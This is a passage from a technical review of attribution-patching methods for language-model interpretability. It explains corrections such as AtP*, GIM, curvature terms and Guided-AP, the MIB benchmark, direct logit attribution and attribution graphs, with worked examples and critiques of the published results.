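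(1.00 + 22 × 0.01) / 23 ≈ 0.05

This is five times the original estimate and should move the component well up the list. But it isn't a better measurement of the effect, because it varies with the number of layers. The same component would score 0.10 in a 12-layer model and about 0.03 in a 48-layer model, although its true effect would be 0.10 in every case. GradDrop can flag that something large may be cancelling, but measuring how much is left requires a real patch.

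To check whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three worst neuron false negatives that GradDrop had corrected. In the example this ratio is 10. The three ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so if its paths cancelled, they must have been indirect.

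### Tests on Pythia models

AtP* is attribution patching with both remedies. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran one set of tests on individual neurons at each position and the other on the query, key, value and output of each attention head. They measured each neuron after its activation function, so the function's flat stretches don't affect the estimate.

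The measure of success was the total number of forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest true effects. A method first ranks the components, then the researcher patches them one by one from the top until all K have been found. A single false negative far down the list therefore adds many forward passes.

Plain attribution patching beat several other ways of saving on real patches, such as patching whole blocks of components at once and searching only the blocks with large effects. AtP* usually did better still. One test prompt asked which country Barcelona is in, with Beijing as the city in the corrupted version, and another was an IOI sentence. The method was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated snippets of text, so its success didn't depend on carefully matched prompts. Finding 90% of the top components took much less compute than finding all of them, which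 shows that few false negatives remained.

Recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention components. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. It also helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because when a component's effects cancel on one prompt, they often don't cancel on another. They therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

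Kramár and colleagues tested only the ranking in these experiments and present no evidence about how close the scores are to the true effects. They corrupted components in the clean run. When they instead restored components in the corrupted run, AtP* did notably worse on IOI, and they had no satisfactory explanation. The asymmetry of the softmax could be part of the reason, since different heads are saturated in the corrupted run, where the gradient is then taken, but they didn't test this. They were also less confident about using AtP* on whole layers, for which they suggest ordinary patching.

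### A bound on what the method missed

No ranking can guarantee that the components at the bottom don't matter. Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical check that needs far fewer patches than testing them all. They select each component at random with a probability of, say, 1%, patch all the selected components together, and record the change in the output. After many repetitions, they take the average change for sets with a particular component and subtract the average for sets without it. If effects add up, the difference estimates that component's own effect. Every repetition provides data about all the components.

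For each component outside the top 1,024, they then test whether the data rule out an effect as large as some threshold θ. The bound is the smallest θ they can rule out for all of these components at a chosen confidence, such as 99%. In one test on Pythia-12B, a component with a large effect was outside the top 1,024, and the check detected it reasonably early. In a test averaged over many prompts, there was no such component, and the bound kept falling as they collected more samples.

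The bound is reliable only to the extent that effects add up. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by the selection probability times the sum of its interactions. Suppose a component has an effect of 1, and patching it together with any one of 1,000 others makes their combined effect 0.05 less than the sum of their separate effects. With a selection probability of 1%, the expected error is 0.01 × 1,000 × (−0.05) = −0.5, so the check measures only half the effect on average. Smaller probabilities reduce the error but require more samples.

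The bound also applies to components one at a time. If two components can each compensate for the loss of the other, both can fall below the bound even if removing them together ruins the output.

### When attention moves to another copy

This kind of redundancy can arise inside a single attention head. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we remove the first position's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays 1. The output changes only if we remove both scores. They call this attention self-repair, by analogy with later layers making up for a damaged one.

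The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let aⱼ be the attention score of position j, sⱼ its weight after the softmax, and gⱼ the gradient of the output metric with respect to that weight. Raising aⱼ raises sⱼ at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers every other weight sₖ at the rate sⱼsₖ, so by the chain rule

∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σₖ sⱼsₖgₖ

where the sum runs over the other positions. The weights add up to 1, so 1 − sⱼ is the sum of the other weights, and the expression becomes

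∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If the head attends to position k and that position holds the same information as j, then gⱼ − gₖ is close to zero. If the head hardly attends to k, then sₖ is close to zero. So every term in the sum is small, even when gⱼ is large.

Recomputing the softmax doesn't always fix this, even though it looks like saturation. For example, a head with attention scores of 6, 6 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0 has an output of 0.999, which is also the output metric here. The table compares three patches. The estimate for patching the two keys together is the sum of the estimates for each key.

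| Patch | True change | Gradient estimate | Estimate with recomputed softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key, lowering its score to 0 | −0.001 | −0.004 | −0.001 |
| First two keys together, lowering both scores to 0 | −0.332 | −0.007 | −0.002 |
| Query, changing the scores to 0, 0 and 6 | −0.994 | −0.015 | −0.994 |

A query affects all the attention scores at once, so recomputing the softmax gives the right answer. For a single key, the tiny estimate is also right, because patching that key alone does almost nothing. The estimate fails when an earlier component influences both keys. The component's true effect includes the effect of changing both keys together, but the backward pass only adds up their separate effects, so its estimate is close to zero.

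Edin and colleagues want the score to reflect the joint effect. Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), divides the attention scores by 2 before calculating the softmax gradient, which flattens the weights used there without changing the forward pass. In the example, the third position's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.024, so its different value counts about 20 times as much in the sum and the gradient no longer vanishes. They chose this change by experiment and didn't derive it from the joint effect. Much larger divisors made the results worse.

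GIM also treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that may depend on the same activation. For instance, if a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product at x = 3 is 12 × 15 = 180. The gradient is 120, so the estimated effect of setting x to zero is 120 × 3 = 360, twice the true effect of 180, and halving the gradient corrects it. But if a component influences only the query, the original estimate is already right and halving makes it wrong. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse for this case.

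They looked for attention self-repair in language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters by selecting heads with important attention weights and checking whether the attended positions had nearly equal gradients. They found it in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

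On the MIB benchmark, GIM was used to find circuits in four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. One of the benchmark's measures is the ratio of a circuit's logit difference to the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes. GIM averaged 2.13 on this measure, compared with 1.56 for the better version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. It had the highest score in 10 of the 11 combinations of model and task. The exception was IOI in GPT-2, where patching every edge individually scored 2.30 and GIM scored 2.24.

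A ratio above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which happens when the circuit leaves out components that oppose that answer. GIM therefore appears to distinguish helpful components from harmful ones well. On the benchmark's other measure, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, GIM tied with EAP-IG at 0.07, and plain EAP was barely worse at 0.08. Edin and colleagues object that this measure ignores signs and penalises methods for finding harmful components. But it is the more relevant measure for someone who wants a circuit that reproduces the model, and GIM has shown no advantage over integrated gradients on it.

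It is also doubtful that the softmax correction explains most of GIM's success. Edin and colleagues removed GIM's changes one at a time and scored the input tokens of several datasets, a test that takes less compute than finding circuits. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, they replaced the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how far the output fell. Averaged over five models, it fell by 66% of its original value both with the full method and without the softmax correction, but by 47% without the constant divisor and 31% without the halving. They also replaced the lowest-scoring tokens first, which should leave the output almost unchanged if the ranking is good. The softmax correction helped a little here. The average drop was 13% with the full method, 18% without the softmax correction, 54% without the constant divisor and 48% without the halving.

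## How far can the linear estimate be corrected?

Kramár and colleagues corrected the linear estimate at one step, the attention softmax, by recomputing that step exactly. Other methods can correct the estimate without knowing which step causes the error, by taking gradients at more points, changing the rules of the backward pass, adding a curvature term, or learning from a small number of real patches.

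The saturated attention head from the previous section is a good test case. It attends to two positions with scores of 6 and 0, and a patch lowers the first score to 0. The table compares estimates of the resulting change in the first position's weight.

| Estimate | Backward passes | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the current score | 1 | −0.015 |
| Gradient halfway to the patched score | 1 | −0.271 |
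| Gradient and curvature at the current score | 2 | −0.059 |
| Gradient and curvature in five steps | 10 | −0.488 |
| Gradients at the middle of ten steps | 10 | −0.498 |
| Real patch (one forward pass) | 0 | −0.498 |

### More points on the path

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the gradient taken halfway has an error of third order in the size of the patch. The gradient at either end has a second-order error. To see why, call the midpoint m, so that the patch runs from m − δ/2 to m + δ/2, and expand the output around m:

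M(m + δ/2) = M(m) + ½M′(m)δ + ⅛M″(m)δ² + …

M(m − δ/2) = M(m) − ½M′(m)δ + ⅛M″(m)δ² − …

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the curvature terms and leaves M′(m)δ plus terms of third order and above. For M = h² at h = 3, the gradient at 3 predicted that setting h to zero would lower the output by 18. The gradient at the midpoint, 1.5, predicts the correct drop of 9. The third-order error can still be large for large patches, and in the attention example the midpoint gradient predicts only about half of the change.

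The result also applies only to replacing the whole activation vector. If we apply only a part v of the full change δ, Tanyel and Ayvaz's proof leaves a second-order error of ½vᵀH(v − δ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives at the midpoint. For example, if M = h₁ × h₂ and both activations go from 0 to 1, the midpoint gradient gives an estimate of ½ for each, which add up to the correct joint effect of 1. But the effect of raising h₁ alone is 0, not ½, because h₂ is still zero. A good estimate for h₁ alone needs a midpoint at which only h₁ has moved, and running the model there takes more compute than patching h₁.

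EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, avoids a separate path for each component by moving the whole prompt at once:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Mix the two prompts' token embeddings in several proportions, from corrupted to clean.
3. Run the model forward and backward on each mixture, and average the gradients at each component's input.
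4. Score each edge as the difference in the sending component's output times the average gradient at the receiving component's input.
5. Keep the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

The number of passes depends on the number of mixtures, not on the number of edges. But adding mixtures doesn't make the scores converge to the patching effects, because all the activations change together along the path. In the earlier network with h₁ = x, h₂ = x² and M = h₁ × h₂, the scores approach ⅓ and ½, although setting either activation alone to zero lowers the output by 1.

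*EAP-GP* (2025) identifies another weakness of EAP-IG, whose straight path doesn't depend on the model and so can have many points where the output is saturated. *EAP-GP* instead uses GradPath, which adjusts each step to the model to avoid regions where the gradient is nearly zero. It scores edges by summing the gradients along this path and keeps the top ones. Avoiding those regions should reduce the noise that Miglani and colleagues found on flat stretches of the path. The scores still measure the same thing, though, because the activations still move together.

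### Changed backward rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep a single backward pass but change how it treats the nonlinear steps. The score of a component is

(activation on the patch prompt − activation on the original prompt) · ρ

where ρ replaces the gradient. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, and standard software can compute it by treating some quantities as constants.

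| Part of the model | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| GELU or SiLU activation function | Write the output as x times a factor, and treat the factor as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Product of two activations in a gate | Halve the gradient |
| Weighted sum | Use the ordinary gradient, or a variant that reduces noise or favours positive contributions |

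RelP's rule for GELU is exact for a baseline of zero, but RelP applies it to differences between prompts, where it can be less accurate than the gradient. GELU(x) is x times Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = 2 the output is 1.95 and the slope is 1.09, so the gradient predicts that setting x to zero lowers the output by 2.17. RelP uses Φ(2) = 0.98 as the slope and gets the correct drop of 1.95. If x is instead 1 on the other prompt, the true drop is 1.11, the gradient predicts 1.09, and RelP's rule predicts 0.98.

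RelP worked well on IOI, the name task from the previous section. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching scores with the effects of real patching on 100 pairs of prompts in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. RelP agreed with real patching better than attribution patching did, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

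Doubling every score would leave the correlation of 0.956 unchanged, so the correlation doesn't show that the scores are the right size. The prompts also came from only three sentence templates. In a second test, on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, circuits of SAE features found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients and took less compute to find.

Treating the attention weights as constants creates a new kind of false negative. A component that matters only because it changes where a head attends gets a score of zero.

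### Adding the curvature term

Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor expansion to the linear estimate:

g · δ + ½δᵀHδ

For an activation with 1,000 entries, the matrix H has a million, but we can compute δᵀHδ without writing H out. We first compute the gradient g and take its dot product with δ, which gives a single number. Differentiating that number gives the vector Hδ, and the dot product of Hδ with δ is δᵀHδ. The calculation takes one forward pass and two backward passes.

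A single curvature correction can fall far short when the output is saturated, as in the attention example, where the slope and curvature are both tiny at a score of 6. It can also overshoot. If M = 1 − exp(−5h) and we patch h from 0 to 1, the linear estimate is 5 and the curvature term is −12.5, for a total of −7.5. The true change is 0.993, so the correction increases the error and gets the sign wrong.

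The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and uses the gradient gₖ and the curvature Hₖ at the start of each:

Σₖ [gₖ · (δ/K) + ½(δ/K)ᵀHₖ(δ/K)]

If the curvature changes along the patch at a rate of at most L, the error with K steps is at most L‖δ‖³/(6K²), so doubling K divides this bound by four. Each step needs two backward passes. We could instead use those 2K passes to compute gradients at midpoints, which is integrated gradients for one component. Under the same assumption, the error bound is then L‖δ‖³/(96K²), which is sixteen times smaller.

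Zhang and Wang tested these corrections on single components, using the log-probability of the correct next token as the output metric. To measure error, they averaged the absolute errors in the scores of the five components with the largest true effects, then divided by the range of the true effects. The table gives these errors as percentages. "Later year" is the task of completing a date range with a later year.

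| Model and task | Attribution patching | One curvature step | Five curvature steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |
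| GPT-2, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, later year | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 | 39.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, later year | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – | 21.2 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual recall | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
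| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | 89.5 |

Five curvature steps cut the error on Llama-3.1-8B's name task from 19.8% to 3.5%. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to a patch too large for one expansion. Three steps were enough to reverse that increase.

With the same number of backward passes, five curvature steps and ten steps of integrated gradients tied on seven of nine tasks, and the curvature method won narrowly on the other two. For GPT-2 on the later-year task, the paper's paired test found a difference of 0.16 percentage points, which the paper treats as a tie, although the row for that task shows a much larger gap in favor of curvature (23.3% against 33.0%). There is little sign that curvature adds anything beyond what more gradients would give.

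More accurate scores helped identify the important heads. On the later-year task in GPT-2, the share of the true top five heads that the method found rose from 70.1% to 83.2%. On IOI, even a single curvature step moved head L4H11 from 27th place to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th. SAE features needed less correction. For about 2,500 features in each of two GPT-2 layers, the uncorrected estimates already correlated above 0.999 with the patching effects. This fits Nanda's results, since a single feature is usually a small part of the residual stream.

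### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score for deciding which estimates to distrust:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g · δ|)

The size of the curvature term relative to the linear estimate can help identify unreliable estimates. In the attention example, this ratio is 0.044/0.015, or about 3, which is a clear warning that the estimate may be far off. Among heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that far off.

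The score contains the curvature term, so computing it already does the work of a single-step correction. The score saves compute only when it is used to choose which components get methods that need more compute, such as several steps or a real patch. It also fails where the slope and the curvature are both zero, as in the redundant pair min(1, h₁ + h₂) when both activations equal 1.

The curvature of a neuron's own activation function f takes less compute to calculate, but it was a poor warning sign in Zhang and Wang's tests. Their correction, ½f″(z)δ², where z is the neuron's value before the activation function, produced errors above 750%. The curvature of the whole network along the patch was 2 to 66 times larger than f″(z), and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. They conclude that the dominant error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the nonlinearity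 at the component.

The test doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If h = f(z) is the neuron's value after the activation function, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = (dM/dh) f″(z) + (d²M/dh²) f′(z)²

Even if the second term were zero, a correction would have to multiply f″(z) by dM/dh, the neuron's influence on the output, to predict anything. The tested correction leaves out this factor, which varies greatly between neurons and can be negative.

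They also found that attribution patching in Pythia-410M had a median error of 35.2% for neurons scored before the activation function and 4.3% for neurons scored after it. Replacing z has the same effect on the rest of the network as replacing f(z), so most of the 35.2% must come from the activation function. Scoring neurons after the activation function is therefore a better remedy than the curvature term, which only reduced the error to 11.7%, and it takes no extra compute.

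### The error that remains on factual recall

When one component is patched alone, integrated gradients should converge exactly to the patching effect, as proved in an earlier section. The table's factual-recall rows are therefore strange, because ten steps still left errors of 32% to 64%. Zhang and Wang don't explain these errors in the main text or the appendices.

The leftover error probably doesn't come from using too few steps. Five curvature steps and ten gradient steps sample the path differently, yet their errors on these tasks differ by at most half a percentage point. More steps should also greatly reduce an error caused by step size, but on Pythia-410M's name task, which has a similar leftover error, 35 steps of integrated gradients did no better than ten (18.5% against 17.3%).

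A mistake that affects every head is also unlikely, because a single curvature step reduced the median error across all heads in Gemma-2-2B to 0.8%. The error seems to be concentrated in the few components with the largest effects.

Two explanations remain plausible. The output may change abruptly over a short stretch of the path, so that both methods step over it. In GPT-2, the curvature changed far faster along patches in the first layer than in the middle of the network, which would make such jumps more likely there. Alternatively, the patch and the estimate may differ in some detail of the setup that matters only for these components. Running hundreds of steps on the five worst heads would distinguish the two explanations, because the error would disappear only in the first case. Until someone does this, the factual-recall figures are better read as an unexplained mismatch than as a limit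 on what correction can achieve.

### Learning from a few real patches

A curvature correction also takes longer than the patch it is meant to replace. In a follow-up with Minxing Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found that on one model a single Hessian-vector product, the calculation behind the curvature term, took as long as about 15 real patches. The table shows their results for factual recall in Gemma-2-9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons. The error in the table is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

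| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.83% | 0.28 |
| Real patches for the largest estimates | 1.73% | 1.29 |
| One curvature step for 256 neurons | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five curvature steps for 256 neurons | 1.76% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, four points, for 256 neurons | 1.76% | 73 |
| Guided-AP | 1.23% | 1.30 |
| Real patches for all neurons | 0 | 53 |

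Patching the entire layer took less than a third as long as running five curvature steps for 256 neurons. Integrated gradients were also faster than the curvature method at the same accuracy, although Zhang and Wang had called them infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters.

Guided-AP, the new method, uses real patches to estimate the error of the neurons it doesn't patch. With a budget of 256 patches per layer, it works as follows:

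1. Sort the neurons by the absolute size of their linear estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Draw 64 neurons at random, the same number from each group, and patch them.
3. Take the median of their errors (true effect minus estimate).
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron that remains unpatched.

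Adding the median error to every estimate helps when the errors tend to have the same sign. Suppose five unpatched neurons have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and −0.1. Their absolute values add up to 1.3, and adding the median of 0.3 to every estimate reduces that total to 0.6. In roughly half of all combinations of prompt and layer in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign.

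The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on IOI. With the representative sample, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, compared with patching the neurons with the largest estimates for the same amount of time.

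The estimates were already good before these improvements. Their total error was under 2%, and both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP is useful for measuring effects accurately across a whole layer, but it makes little difference to someone who only wants a shortlist of important neurons.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to learn each attention head's typical error from one set of prompts and apply it to others. This reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect biased sampling, because they measured heads mainly on the prompts where those heads had large estimates. Suppose a head's estimate is too high by 1 on a tenth of the prompts and right on the rest, so its average is too high by 0.1. If we measure the head only on the bad prompts, its typical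 error appears to be 1, and subtracting that from the average leaves it too low by 0.9.

Learning the errors also takes compute. Where the correction helped, it made up for that compute only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, real patches were always the better use of the time.

### The MIB benchmark and learned scores

Researchers often care less about the effect of each component than about finding a good circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, tests this on four language models with tasks such as IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For each circuit size k, it keeps the k highest-scoring components and replaces all the others with their values on another prompt. If D(k) is the resulting logit difference between the right and wrong answers, the circuit's faithfulness is

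(D(k) − D(0)) / (D(all) − D(0))

Faithfulness is 0 for a circuit that does nothing and 1 for a circuit that matches the full model. The benchmark's main score is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the components to all of them.

Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in this score. First, faithfulness has no upper limit, so a circuit that exaggerates the behaviour can make up for others that fail. Second, half of the area comes from circuits with more than half of the components, and only a tenth comes from circuits with less than a tenth. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25.

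A ranking whose circuits match the full model at every size scores about 1. A second ranking has a faithfulness of 0 for every circuit up to 10% of the components, 5 at both 20% and 50%, and 1 for the full model. It scores 3.25, even though its small circuits reproduce none of the model's behavior and its larger ones behave very differently from the model.

Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns the scores by training on circuits of all sizes. All components start with a score of zero. Each training step then does the following:

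1. Pick a circuit size k at random, and a pair of prompts.
2. Give each component a weight σ(s + c), where s is its score, σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, and c is the constant that makes the weights add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's activation mixed with its value on the other prompt. A weight of 1 keeps the activation, and a weight of 0 replaces it.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the mixed model preserves the original behaviour better.

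For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k = 2. Every weight rises as the circuit grows, so larger circuits contain the smaller ones, like the nested dolls the method is named after.

This procedure begins as linear attribution. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient in the first step is equivalent to gradient × activation difference, after subtracting an average. One step of plain gradient descent gives, in expectation, a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training goes beyond both methods, because each new gradient depends on which other components currently have high scores.

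Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and led on every combination of model and task by between 46% and 343%. But a score so far above 1 means that the circuits exaggerate the behaviour. The training maximises the same logit difference that the benchmark measures, so it rewards this exaggeration.

Arora and colleagues therefore add a second measure, compactness. It counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer, which can't exceed 100%, and gives small circuits more weight by measuring size on a logarithmic scale. They report that their method also does well on compactness, which is better evidence that it finds the components that matter. The learned scores rank components in the order to keep them, but only for the task in the training data. They still don't estimate the effect of patching a component.

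### Why rankings of methods disagree

GIM beat edge attribution patching by a wide margin on MIB's main score (see the previous section). But when Zhang and Wang used GIM to find the most important individual attention heads, it did worse than plain attribution patching in 17 of the 18 comparisons they tabulate. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching found 46.2% of the true top five heads and GIM found 24.4%.

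Both results can be right because the tests measure different effects. A circuit test replaces everything outside the circuit at once, while the single-head test replaces only one head. When an attention head attends to two copies of the same information, GIM raises the copies' scores to reflect their joint effect, so the scores overestimate the effect of a single patch.

The tests also differ in how they use signs. Recognising which components are harmful raises MIB's main score but not the score on the single-head test, which ranks by absolute size.

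The two studies may not have tested the same method. Zhang and Wang describe their version of GIM as a change to the softmax's backward pass, the part of GIM that contributed least in the experiments by Edin and colleagues.

Better estimates of single effects often lead to better circuits. Zhang and Wang applied five curvature steps to individual edges in six combinations of model and task. In five of the six combinations, this beat EAP and EAP-IG on both MIB's main score and the distance from the full model's behaviour. For GPT-2 on IOI, it reached a main score of 2.24, close to the 2.30 that Edin and colleagues report for patching every edge. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on IOI, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 and the curvature method only 2.15.

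All these corrections approach the result of real patching, which isn't the best way to choose a circuit either. Arora and colleagues' learned scores beat a baseline that patched components one at a time. Those patches have no approximation error, but they measure each component with the rest of the model intact, while a circuit has to work with almost everything else removed.

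## Does freezing the nonlinear parts make linear attribution exact?

We can remove the nonlinear steps rather than correct the linear estimate for them. We run the model once, record every attention weight and normalisation divisor, and treat these numbers as constants. Each attention head then computes a fixed weighted sum of the vectors it reads, and normalisation divides by a fixed number. If we also find a linear stand-in for the MLP layers, the whole computation is linear and the credits add up exactly.

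Freezing the nonlinear parts makes linear attributions exact for the frozen network, but not necessarily for the original. Suppose an attention head reads two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, so its weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the tokens' values are 3 and 1. The head's output is 2.76, and with the weights frozen, the attribution to the first token is 0.88 × 3 = 2.64. If we set the first token's vector to zero in the original model, its score and value both become 0. Both weights become 0.5 and the output becomes 0.5, so the output falls by 2.26 rather than 2.64.

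### Direct logit attribution

The simplest method of this kind freezes only the final normalisation, then credits each term in the residual stream's final sum separately. If S is the divisor in the final normalisation, and u is the direction in the stream that raises the output metric, a component that wrote the vector c gets the credit

(u · c) / S

For a logit difference, u is one token's column of the final matrix minus the other's. This is direct logit attribution, which needs one forward pass and no gradients.

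Suppose the stream has two dimensions, u is (1, −1), and the components write the vectors below. The root mean square of the final vector (7, 1) is 5, so S = 5.

| Component | Output | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Early head | (10, 0) | 2 |
| Later head | (−9, 0) | −1.8 |
| MLP layer | (4, −1) | 1 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 1.2 |

The credits add up to the logit difference of 1.2, and the early head appears to push the output toward the first token while the later head pushes it away. But suppose the later head only reads the early head's output and writes back −0.9 times that vector. If we remove the early head, the later one also writes nothing, so the logit difference falls by 0.2 with the divisor held at 5, or by 0.04 if the divisor is allowed to change. The early head's credit of 2 is its correct direct effect for a fixed divisor, but it is at least ten times the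 head's total effect.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this pattern in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers. Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components clear old information out of the residual stream to make room for new information. To look for this, Janiak and colleagues measured how much of a component's output b remains in the stream a at a later point:

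(a · b) / ‖b‖²

This ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention step. Six of the eight heads in that step wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the early head's output. When the researchers subtracted the early head's output from what those six heads read as values, the ratio stayed at 0.91. So the six heads were responding to the early head, not opposing it by coincidence.

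The erasure also appeared in the credits. Across 30 samples of text, the early head's credit had a correlation of −0.70 with the credit of the heads that erase it. For each unit of credit to the early head, the erasing heads got about −0.61 on average. This calculation counted only what the erasing heads wrote in response to the early head.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts on which the early head received large credit for the right answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". They replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, and its credit for preferring "bottom" to "top" hardly changed. The same replacement greatly changed the credits of the other high-scoring heads they tested. They concluded that the early head doesn't directly contribute to these predictions.

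A more exact reading is that the head contributes the same amount whatever the prompt. Direct logit attribution uses a baseline of zero, and by that measure the head does push towards "bottom". Its contribution would be close to zero if the baseline were its output on another text, which is the better answer for someone asking how the model used the cupboard sentence. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and patching the head. They studied one head in one small model and don't claim that erasure is common.

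### Attribution graphs

Direct logit attribution covers only the last step of a computation. To trace a chain of steps through the model, we also have to get through the MLP layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this at Anthropic for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. Their method produces an attribution graph for one prompt:

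1. Train a replacement for the MLP layers, made of sparsely active features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention weights, its normalisation divisors and the errors in the replacement's outputs.
3. Hold all of these fixed, adding the errors back as constants.
4. Compute the linear effect of every active feature on every later feature and on the output.
5. Prune the graph to the parts with the most influence on the output.
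6. Test the resulting story by changing features in the original model.

The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder, unlike a sparse autoencoder, predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features replace the nonlinear calculation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token, and an error of 21.7%.

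Without correction for these errors, the 18-layer model and its replacement chose the same top token on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest ones. Adding the errors back and fixing the attention weights and divisors makes the two models agree exactly on the prompt. This agreement isn't evidence that the features are good, because the error terms would make even a transcoder with random features match exactly.

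An edge in the graph is gradient × activation on the frozen network, or aₛw, where aₛ is the source feature's activation and w is the gradient of the target feature's input with respect to aₛ. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, but the feature then applies a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a feature receives 2 from one feature, −0.5 from another and 0.3 from an error term. Its input is 1.8, which is above the threshold, so its activation is also 1.8. Removing the first source lowers the input to −0.2, which switches the feature off. Its activation falls by 1.8, although the edge was 2.

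The graph also omits features that the threshold keeps off. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. This suppression helps explain why the model answered a question, but the graph can't show it because the suppressed features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about a known person and an invented one.

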